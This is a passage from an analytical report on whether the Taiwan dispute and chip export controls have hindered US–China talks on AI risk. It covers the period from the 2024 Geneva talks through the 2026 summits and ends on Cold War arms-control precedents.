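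| May 2024 | Geneva talks on the 14th | Lai takes office on the 20th; drills begin on the 23rd |
| July 2024 | United States co-sponsors China's UN resolution | Beijing confirms the arms control freeze |
| August 2024 | Second round agreed in principle | Wang repeats the demand on arms |
| October 2024 | No meeting | Drills on the 14th; new US arms sale on the 25th |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on the 16th | Xi lists Taiwan first among his red lines |

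The October sale of air defence missiles and radars was worth about $2 billion, nearly twice the combined value of the four approvals that preceded the arms control freeze. Three weeks later Xi agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons, the subject of the frozen talks, although Beijing had not lifted the freeze and Washington had not met Beijing's conditions. At Lima Xi warned Biden about Lai's "true nature" and said that peace in the Strait and Taiwan independence were as irreconcilable as water and fire, but he did not withhold the agreement on AI over Taiwan.

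This is good evidence against strict linkage, but weaker evidence that AI talks are safe from the Taiwan dispute. The Lima sentence required almost nothing of Beijing, which did not have to host a delegation, answer questions about its arsenal or meet again. Xi also had something to gain. The Foreign Ministry used its account of the meeting to say that China was ready to work with the next administration, and a small success on nuclear weapons made that offer look more serious.

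The Chinese defence minister's refusal to meet Lloyd Austin in Laos, days after the Lima summit, suggests that Beijing decides which meetings to hold more by the kind of meeting than by its subject. The arms sale had been public since October, so it cannot explain why Xi met Biden one week and his minister refused to see Austin the next. A meeting with an outgoing defence secretary was easier to give up than a summit. Talks between AI officials, had any been scheduled that month, would have been easier to give up too.

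## AI talks and the delayed arms package, 2025–2026

American and Chinese officials held no official meeting on AI for more than two years after Geneva. When they met again in September 2026, Trump had yet to decide on a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that had been pending for months, and the package has remained delayed throughout the new AI dialogue.

### From Busan to Beijing

Trump and Xi held their first summit of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade war. China promised to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, lift its controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Washington suspended its higher tariffs until 10 November 2026. It also delayed a rule against affiliates of blacklisted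 Chinese companies until the same date, as Fox Business reported in *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Trump told reporters on the flight home that Taiwan "never came up". According to the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, but the two leaders did not set up talks on it.

Seven weeks later, on 17 December, the Trump administration announced the $11 billion arms package, which included rocket launchers, howitzers and attack drones. Beijing sanctioned American defence companies on 26 December. On 29 and 30 December its forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports in live-fire drills called Justice Mission 2025. But Beijing did not withdraw its invitation to Trump.

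In late April 2026, about two weeks before Trump's visit, Wang Yi told Marco Rubio by phone that Taiwan was the biggest risk in the relationship. Wang urged Washington to make the right choice and "create new space for bilateral cooperation", according to China Daily (2026). He was offering cooperation as well as giving a warning, though he did not say what kinds of cooperation.

At the Beijing summit in mid-May, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan, and the two leaders also discussed AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the visit did not mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*.

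Beijing agreed to AI talks five months after what was then the largest arms sale to Taiwan, and without any public promise from Trump about the next one. Trump may have given a hint in private, since he said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed the sales at length.

### Preparing for talks while the package waited

Trump gave no decision over the summer. "We're looking at that," he told reporters aboard Air Force One on 5 June (Taipei Times, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*, 2026). A week later, Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, expected the sale to go ahead (Dang, *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump*, 2026).

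Preparations for AI talks continued in the meantime. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner relayed a Reuters report that the two governments planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). It would be their first AI dialogue under Trump. Both governments were still wary of each other. Washington was considering whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their most capable models, according to Quartz (2026).

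U.S. and Chinese officials began talking informally at G20 meetings around the start of September. Michael Kratsios met China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and Scott Bessent had "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese counterparts at a finance meeting. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

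### The threat to cancel Xi's visit

On 9 September, the Heritage Foundation wrote that a White House review was still holding up the arms package and that China would probably seek further delay. Three days later, Kyodo reported that Beijing would cancel the summit if Washington approved new arms sales beforehand.

Beijing was in a good position to make such a threat. Trump had publicly set a date for the visit and promised a state dinner, and seemed eager for diplomatic achievements before the November midterm elections. China had not officially announced the visit, so it could have stayed away without breaking a public commitment.

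The reported threat, however, concerned only the leaders' meeting and arms sales approved before it. Kyodo's sources did not describe any threat to the AI talks, and one said that China "is not hindering dialogue with the United States", as The Straits Times reported. They also did not say what Beijing would do if Trump approved the package after Xi had gone home.

The threat may have prolonged the delay but cannot have caused it, because the delay was already months old. In August, Congressman Michael McCaul expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon, and approving it in mid-September would have put the summit at risk. But Trump had announced no plan to approve it that month, and he had other possible reasons to wait, including the war with Iran and the trade talks.

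On 20 September China's vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent called the talks successful and said they had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges on economic and trade issues at some length but gave AI only one sentence, at the end.

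Both governments used their trade negotiators to discuss AI, instead of the diplomats and security officials who had led the talks in Geneva. This may give the new talks some of the protection from the Taiwan dispute that trade talks have had.

### One agreement in two texts

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, and each government published a list of results at the end of the visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two lists' passages on AI are short and mostly agree.

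| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents", which it does not define | For "AI incidents", which it does not define |
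| Word for the technology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" and lists no agreement on a name |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The clearest disagreement is over the name. Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026) reports that Trump said on 25 September that Xi had accepted "Super Intelligence" as the new term. The Chinese list published the next day uses "AI" throughout. Xi may have agreed to let Americans use their own term, or may simply not have objected.

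The name could cause confusion. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. A duty officer who took "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense might not report an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a hospital's computers. The two governments could prevent this with a one-line definition. The larger problem is that the meeting produced two accounts of what Xi had agreed to, so later agreements that only one side has described call for caution.

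Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place. This was most likely the New York meeting four days before the summit. If so, officials held the first exchange before the leaders formally approved the dialogue and while the reported threat to cancel the summit still stood.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua, which listed this separately from the eight main results. The memorandum is more directly relevant to a clash near Taiwan than the AI dialogue is, and it concerns the kind of military contact that Beijing has cut off most often.

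Xi raised Taiwan at the meeting, but neither text mentions it. A list of results contains what the two sides agree on, and they do not agree on Taiwan. Leaving it out let them publish similar lists. In its introduction to an experts' discussion, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) named Taiwan among the difficult questions the summit left unresolved.

Two items on the Chinese list may refer to Taiwan indirectly. One says the relationship should rest on "respect", which Beijing defines to include respect for its territorial claims. The other says that China and the United States were allies in the Second World War. In a phone call in November 2025, Xi had told Trump that Taiwan's return to China was an integral part of the post-war order. An American could agree to both items without noticing that a reader in Beijing could see them as groundwork for China's claim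 to Taiwan.

On 28 September, Beijing described dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The next day, ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the $14 billion arms package was still on hold.

### The exchange due in November

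It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. According to Prokerala, the South Korean news agency Yonhap took the White House text to refer to the Trump–Xi meeting expected in Shenzhen. Bessent's speech of 10 November fits that reading. The Straits Times reported that he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He then travelled there with Trump. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session with named delegations, as both had done for Geneva.

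If the AI exchange took place only at the summit, it had to share the leaders' time with trade, Taiwan and the war with Iran. Two presidents could agree on a principle in those conditions but not compare methods for testing models, which Bessent had said he expected the two sides to do. Specialists may have met without publicity, but if they did not, the dialogue has so far produced less technical discussion than the one-day meeting in Geneva.

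The September texts also set no date after November. The new dialogue could therefore lapse as the Geneva talks did, without either government cancelling it.

### What Bessent said about military AI

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This is the most substantial result reported from the summit. According to AsiaOne, Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip.

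Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version is much broader than the other two. If a Chinese commander ordered a blockade of a Taiwanese port and AI then steered 300 drones and chose which ships to disable, the third and narrowest version would be satisfied because a human had launched the operation. The first version would also require a human to take part in the decision about each ship.

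The Lima statement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Shenzhen understanding extends to conventional war, including a war over Taiwan. But the Shenzhen understanding requires only that a human be involved in the decision, while at Lima Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human "control". Involvement is a weaker standard, because an officer who has four seconds to approve a target selected by a machine is involved in the decision without controlling it.

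Neither country would have to change much to comply. The Pentagon already requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Beijing defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost no real system would break the rule. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a "major" operation. Sinking a warship surely qualifies, but using a swarm of drones to follow one for a week without firing might not.

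The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than for the one in Lima, where both governments published the same English sentence. The Shenzhen understanding became public when Treasury Secretary Bessent described it in a television interview. In the Chinese account of the summit, Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", which is much vaguer than a rule about weapons. Xi had said in September that AI must stay under human control, so Beijing has no obvious reason to disown what Bessent described. But American officials could not hold China to wording it has not published.

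Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks on the day of the summit, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Many nuclear risks do not involve AI, such as one country mistaking another's missile test for an attack, so the announcement does not confirm Bessent's account. The announcement would matter more for AI if the three leaders had repeated the Lima sentence, since Russia had earlier resisted such language.

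Even a loose understanding on military AI is some evidence that the talks can have substance despite the Taiwan dispute. Military AI is the AI subject closest to a war over the island, and according to Bessent the two leaders did not avoid it. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. He said this in the week that Washington tightened its chip rules, and he was referring to the technology race, not to arms sales to Taiwan.

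### Did holding back the arms buy the talks?

The AI dialogue took shape over three summits in 2026, while the $14 billion arms package was delayed. This is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if Trump approved the package. Because no large arms sale took place that year, the talks would have gone equally well whether Beijing was determined to leave them over any such sale or had privately decided never to.

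The $11 billion package of December 2025 is a better, but still partial, test of whether Beijing closes talks after every large arms sale. Beijing did not publicly close any in response. But the AI dialogue did not yet exist, so Beijing could not suspend it, and the five months before the next summit gave both governments time to calm down. Trump had also not yet said that arms sales depended on China. Because he has since said so and then waited for months, an approval would look like a change of mind, and Beijing might react more strongly to it than it did to the December sale.

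Some of the evidence suggests that the AI talks were part of what Washington received for delaying the arms package. In April, Wang connected Taiwan with "new space" for cooperation, and Beijing reportedly made the September summit conditional on no new arms sales. Trump called the package a negotiating chip. If this reading is right, approving the package would end the bargain.

Alternatively, both governments may have wanted to talk about AI regardless of the arms package. Beijing agreed to a dialogue in May, after a record arms sale. In July, officials were planning the September talks even though Trump could have approved the next package at any time, and Yui and McCaul both expected him to approve it. The two governments also had their own reasons to talk. In early September, Xiao pointed to the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI systems and found it remarkable that the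 two countries had gone so long without official talks.

The evidence better supports the second reading of why AI was on the agenda. Restraint over Taiwan probably did more to protect the summit than to put AI on the agenda. If Trump had approved the missiles in early September, Xi might well have stayed at home, but Bessent and He Lifeng could still have discussed AI in New York. Their dialogue would have lacked the leaders' approval, and Chinese officials rarely agree to much without it.

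Each step in the dialogue so far has relied on a leaders' meeting, which is a weakness. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold talks, set up the dialogue in Washington and apparently treated Shenzhen as the next exchange. China could therefore halt the dialogue by refusing the next summit, without singling out AI.

The effect of an arms sale on the dialogue also depends on what Beijing wants from it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* inferred from the officials involved in 2024 that China saw AI talks, much like the earlier climate talks, mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. The Americans treated them more as a specialised channel for managing risk. If Beijing still takes that view, an arms sale that soured the relationship would remove much of its reason for attending. If Beijing mainly wanted to prevent accidents, the sale would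 not weaken its reason to attend.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, argues that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. Both sides probably see value in the AI dialogue, but its meetings are not yet regular and its subject, "risks and benefits", is broad. The paper's main model is the U.S.-China meetings on safety at sea. Beijing has interrupted those meetings over Taiwan and later resumed them, so even a dialogue that met all three conditions might be suspended for a time.

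### The package and the Miami summit

The $14 billion package was still awaiting Trump's approval on 22 October, according to eNCA, and he does not appear to have approved it since. Analysts had expected him to wait until the year's summits were over. One remains, at the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend and that "we understand each other perfectly" (translated from Russian).

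The Trump-Xi meeting in Miami may matter more than the G20 summit itself. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, July 2026) cited sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the G20 agenda and saw Miami as a setting for that meeting. According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any agreement on AI risk in Miami is likely to be between Washington and Beijing.

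Trade gives both leaders a reason to avoid a confrontation until then. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and the future of the trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027. If Trump approves the arms package before Xi arrives, Beijing can repeat its September threat. If he approves it between the summit and 10 January, he puts the truce at risk. After 10 January he would have fewer diplomatic reasons to wait, but Beijing could respond to an approval by declining to set a date for the next AI exchange.

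## Whether Taiwan and chip controls are separate barriers

The AI dialogue survived Washington's November 2026 chip rules. Trump has not approved the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, so nobody knows whether the dialogue would survive that too. Earlier events give some guidance, because if one of the two disputes is the real barrier, talks should suffer after events in that dispute and continue after events in the other.

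### What followed each chip rule and each Taiwan trigger

The table lists seven times technology controls were tightened and five events involving Taiwan, and shows what happened to AI and arms control talks in the three months after each.

| Date | Dispute | Event | AI and arms talks in the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Taiwan | Pelosi visits Taipei | None existed; Beijing closes military and other channels |
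| October 2022 | Chips | First broad controls | None existed; the leaders meet in Bali |
| April 2023 | Taiwan | Taiwan's president meets the US Speaker in California | None existed; Wang Yi meets Biden's national security adviser |
| October 2023 | Chips | Tighter limits on AI chips | First nuclear arms control talks; Woodside agreement to hold AI talks |
| June 2024 | Taiwan | Sale of drones and loitering munitions | Beijing confirms the arms control freeze, then agrees in principle to a second AI round |
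| October 2024 | Taiwan | Sale of air defence missiles and radars | Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons; China's defence minister declines a meeting |
| December 2024 | Chips | Limits on memory and more chipmaking tools | No meetings; Biden leaves office |
| January 2025 | Chips | AI Diffusion Rule | No meetings; Trump takes office |
| April 2025 | Chips | Halt to H20 sales | No meetings |
| September 2025 | Chips | Rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | No meetings; Xi names AI in Busan as a field for cooperation |
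| December 2025 | Taiwan | $11 billion arms package | No talks under way; Beijing announces no closures |
| November 2026 | Chips | Limits on rented computing power | Understanding on military AI three days later; the three months run to February 2027 |

Beijing closed or refused some kind of talks after three of the twelve events, and all three concerned Taiwan. If Beijing's three responses had followed events at random, all three would have followed Taiwan events about one time in 22. That figure depends on which events are in the list. The list omits two smaller arms sales to Taiwan, which Washington approved in December 2023 and February 2024, and Beijing closed no talks in the three months after either. Including them raises the probability to about one in ten.

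Only one of the three responses affected arms control talks, and none affected AI talks. Beijing has never publicly closed AI talks over Taiwan or over chips.

Most of the chip rules are also weak evidence on whether chip controls block dialogue, because there were no AI or arms talks for Beijing to break off. Talks were under way or in preparation on only three occasions, in October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026. After two of these, the leaders soon reached an agreement on AI, but both agreements required little of Beijing. At Woodside the leaders promised only to talk, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. Beijing was just as willing to make an undemanding agreement in Lima, three weeks after an arms sale to Taiwan.

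Washington allowed H20 chip sales to China again in July 2025 and approved limited H200 exports in January 2026, but no AI talks followed within three months of either decision. Beijing agreed to the present dialogue in May 2026, four months after the H200 decision and five months after the $11 billion arms package for Taiwan. The timing is therefore weak evidence that either chip controls or Taiwan was the barrier.

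The comparison is therefore slight evidence that Beijing is more likely to break off talks over Taiwan than over chip controls. That evidence applies to security talks in general and hardly at all to talks on AI.

### Who chose the dates

Washington chooses the dates of chip rules and arms sales, and it tends to avoid those on which they would do the most damage. The table therefore probably omits the most provocative steps in both disputes, which makes the comparison weaker than it would be if the timing were random.

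Summit dates also make it harder to tell whether the two barriers are separate. The Woodside meeting took place during an Asia-Pacific summit hosted by the United States, and the Shenzhen meeting during one hosted by China. Governments set such dates long in advance. Beijing kept those meetings despite the dispute over chips, much as it received Trump in May 2026 despite the $11 billion package. So far neither dispute has stopped a summit that Xi wanted, although Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel one over Taiwan.

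Beijing may also care who in Washington was responsible for the November rules. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's cabinet was divided over how to deal with advanced American chips reaching China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing saw such divisions as a driver of the rules. She argued that this gave them a reason to protect their relationship with the president.

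Xi's behaviour that week fits this explanation. He was proposing cooperation on AI as Trump arrived, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi also met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

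Beijing would find it harder to excuse Trump for the arms package than for the chip rules, because he has publicly called the package his negotiating chip. Its mild response to the chip rules is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to the arms package.

The November test isn't over. The Miami summit, the end of the trade truce and the start of a new Congress all fall before mid-February. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told China Money Network that the Democrats were signalling a push for stricter controls on advanced chips. Beijing could also retaliate by restricting mineral exports, since its suspension of the 2024 export ban was due to expire in late November. If Trump approves the arms package in the same weeks as another chip rule, outsiders will struggle to tell which one Beijing is responding to.

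### Beijing's account of one dispute

All this assumes that Beijing sees Taiwan and chip controls as separate disputes. The ministries that deal with Washington mostly speak as if it does. The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry protested against the new chip rules on 17 November, and the accounts by Xinhua and Global Times do not report either ministry mentioning Taiwan. Two days later, Xi spoke about guarding against AI's safety risks and, in the next sentence, about Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention chips or export controls.

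China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles dealings with the island, links Taiwan and chip controls. In June 2026 its spokesperson Chen Binhua was asked about reports that Taipei might criminalise unauthorised exports of AI chips to the mainland. Chen said that, if true, the reports showed Lai's party seeking American support for its "secessionist agenda", according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). In July, asked about fears in Taiwan that TSMC was turning into "USMC", he called the company's investment in the United States a "token of allegiance" from a party that relies on America to pursue independence, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026).

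Another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, gave the fullest version on 2 December, when a reporter asked about TSMC's reported plan to spend $22.6 billion on chip factories in Texas. According to state broadcaster CCTV, Zhu said Lai's party was willing to be a pawn in an American policy of "using Taiwan to contain China" (translated from Chinese) and a cash machine for the return of American manufacturing. She predicted that transferring advanced chipmaking would hollow out the island's industry.

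In this account, Lai's party wants American protection and in return offers TSMC's factories and limits on what the mainland can buy. Washington gains an industry and a way to hold China back. Arms sales and chip controls are then parts of the same exchange, so there is little point in asking which is the more fundamental barrier.

Taiwan's own government sometimes draws a similar connection between the island and the AI race, though approvingly. On 3 November its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that Washington could not win its technology contest with China without Taiwan. *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Lin called the island an "indispensable" partner and said Taiwan and the United States were on the same team. Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica, an American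 initiative on secure chip supply chains, although the State Department lists it as a "Non-Signatory Participant".

### What Taipei has conceded

TSMC is moving some production to the United States. In July 2026 it announced a further $100 billion for factories in Arizona, bringing its planned American investment to $265 billion. Beijing responded by accusing Taipei of selling the island's interests to the United States, according to Hoje Macau's *TSMC* (2026). Taiwan's government approves the company's transfers to its American subsidiary in instalments. By early July it had approved six, worth $44 billion in total, Global Times reported.

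American pressure is part of the reason. Under a trade deal of January 2026, the United States capped its tariff on most Taiwanese goods at 15%. Taiwanese technology companies were to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taipei promised credit guarantees of the same amount. Howard Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February that this was impossible and that the most advanced production would stay in Taiwan. At the time of the deal, TSMC's Arizona plant made 4-nanometre chips, while its factories in Taiwan had begun producing more advanced 2-nanometre chips.

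Taipei has also introduced its own export controls. In June 2025 it put Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on a list of organisations to which Taiwanese companies need a permit to send strategic goods. A year later officials were considering much stricter rules. Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, and the government wanted more legal powers to stop smugglers re-exporting servers containing Nvidia chips, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The proposed rules would cover all customers on the mainland and were part of trade talks with Washington, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

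Taipei has not been eager to do Washington's bidding, however. Its leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). In early November, five months after the first reports, they were still only considering tighter controls. Zhu condemned the idea anyway. She also said that attempts to contain the mainland's technology would never work, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026).

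Prosecuting chip smugglers in Taiwan would make it easier to verify any agreed limit on training large models, but Beijing would see the prosecutions as Taipei joining an American blockade.

TSMC's move also weakens an argument for peace. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that Washington use American dependence on Taiwan's factories to persuade both Beijing and Americans that the island's stability matters. Each factory in Arizona reduces that dependence a little. If Cheng keeps the best production at home, the argument will hold for years.

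### Words for voters and demands on Washington

Much of the Chinese talk about TSMC is propaganda for people in Taiwan. The Taiwan Affairs Office does not negotiate technology controls with the United States. Its spokespeople direct their criticism at Lai's party, repeat worries that many Taiwanese already have about losing TSMC, and present the mainland as the better business partner. In June, Chen ended his attack on the export controls by inviting Taiwanese companies to invest in the mainland. These statements contain no request that Washington could grant in a negotiation.

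The Commerce Ministry, by contrast, addressed its November protest to the American government. It objected to a particular rule, asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi has also made specific requests of Trump over Taiwan, asking him to restrain arms sales and oppose independence. There is no clear sign that Beijing has asked Washington to stop TSMC from building in America, or offered anything in return.

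The two barriers are not completely separate. In its November protest, the Commerce Ministry promised to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", and sovereignty is the principle Beijing invokes over Taiwan. In Lima, Xi listed both Taiwan and China's right to development among his red lines. Officials may apply these stock phrases to a chip rule out of habit, but Beijing could use them to treat the two grievances as one whenever it wished.

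### Has anyone raised TSMC in AI talks?

There is no clear evidence that either government has linked Taiwan to chip controls in talks on AI risk. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, Chinese delegates complained about export controls, which cover many chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, but the published accounts describe a complaint about American policy, not Taiwan.

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI and that Nvidia's H200 chips had also come up, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but as far as is publicly known, the two leaders treated the chips as a question of American export licences.

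TSMC may have come up at the May summit even though the official accounts do not mention it. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary explicitly referred to competition over technology, yet Trump said that the H200 had come up. Both governments also have reasons to keep TSMC out of the AI dialogue. If Washington discussed the company's future with Beijing, Taipei would suspect a bargain at its expense. Beijing regards TSMC as a Chinese company on Chinese territory and would not want to negotiate over it as if it were foreign.

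### Three ways the disputes could fit together

Disputes over Taiwan may determine whether the two governments talk, while chip controls limit what the talks can achieve. Beijing's closures of military and arms control channels fit this explanation, as does its reported threat to cancel Xi's visit in September. The Geneva meeting also fits, since it went ahead days before Lai's inauguration but achieved little, partly because the Americans would not negotiate over chips. The two years after Geneva fit less well, because the AI talks lapsed without Beijing blaming Taiwan. Chip controls are also not the only limit on what talks can achieve, since rules for military drones would be hard to agree on even without them.

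Chips may instead determine whether talks happen, while Taiwan limits what they can cover. The best evidence for this is that the second round of talks under Biden never took place. But Beijing agreed to AI talks a month after the October 2023 chip rules, and in September 2026 it approved a dialogue while most of the American controls were still in force. The controls may have delayed Beijing's participation, but they have not prevented it.

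The third answer is that both disputes come from a single rivalry. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's basic decision to compete strategically with China, according to China Money Network. Kulacki explained the arms control freeze of 2024 similarly. If they are right, settling either dispute would help less than its critics hope, because each government would bring the same suspicion to the next subject.

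This view explains the two governments' mistrust well, but it is a poor explanation of why they let one dialogue lapse in 2024 and set up another in 2026. The rivalry was equally real in both years, so something else must have changed, most likely how much each leader wanted a calm year. That would explain why Trump held back the missiles and why Xi greeted him so warmly two days after the chip rules.

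Beijing can apparently discuss AI alongside tariffs while leaving Taiwan to Xi and the diplomats, which would be harder if AI and Taiwan were a single dispute. In May, the Council on Foreign Relations listed advanced chips, AI, Taiwan and export controls together among the hard questions that the new US–China Board of Trade seemed to leave "outside the room". By September the trade negotiators had taken up AI but not Taiwan, in talks that China Daily described mainly as economic consultations.

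The first answer probably fits best, since Beijing has halted security talks over disputes about Taiwan but not about chips. For AI talks alone, the evidence is too limited to rule out the third answer. The second, the reverse of the first, is the least likely.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The effect of Taiwan would be easiest to separate from that of chip controls if the US announced an arms sale to Taiwan at least three months before or after any new chip rule, when the next AI exchange already had a date. If Beijing cancelled that exchange, Taiwan would look like the dispute that decides whether talks happen. If the delegates met anyway, that explanation would lose most of its support. Beijing's choice of which talks to cancel would be stronger evidence than the reason it gave.

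The opposite case is happening now, with new chip rules in force and the arms package on hold. If Beijing sets a date for another AI exchange by mid-February, it will be hard to argue that chip controls decide whether the two sides talk. That argument will be much stronger than it is now if Beijing refuses while the arms package is still on hold.

A concession on chips would test whether chip controls limit what the talks can achieve. Suppose Washington licensed a much better chip than the H200, and within a few months Beijing agreed to share technical details of AI accidents that it had previously withheld. That would suggest the controls had been holding back the talks. If Beijing accepted the chips but its diplomats still shared nothing of substance, the cause would more likely be secrecy or the wider rivalry.

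Outsiders could also learn from what Chinese negotiators ask for in return when the Americans want something on AI. A request for chips would suggest that technology controls are the barrier, while a request for fewer missiles would suggest that Taiwan is. A request about TSMC's factories would be the first sign that Chinese negotiators were using the account the Taiwan Affairs Office has given in press briefings.

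The test with the missiles may be a long way off. According to *Arms, chips and communiqués*, Trump reportedly wanted to delay the $14 billion package until 2028 or 2029, near the end of his term. New chip rules are likely to come much sooner, so observers may see how Beijing treats AI talks after several more chip controls before they see how it treats them after a large arms sale.

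## How Cold War arms talks fared during crises

No large arms sale to Taiwan has yet tested the AI dialogue. The closest comparison is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons while they clashed over Cuba, Czechoslovakia, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Kissinger and Allison drew on that history to argue for AI talks. But the clashes also ended some of the superpowers' talks, and those failures are at least as useful a guide.

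### A hotline after Cuba, a postponement after Prague

In October 1962 the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype line, known as the hotline. In August 1963, together with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

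Neither agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to settle their differences over Cuba, and they kept the hotline open through every later quarrel. This is the most encouraging precedent for the AI incident channel. However, the two governments set up the hotline only after a crisis had frightened both leaders. American negotiators had proposed faster communications between governments in April 1962, six months before the crisis, without result.

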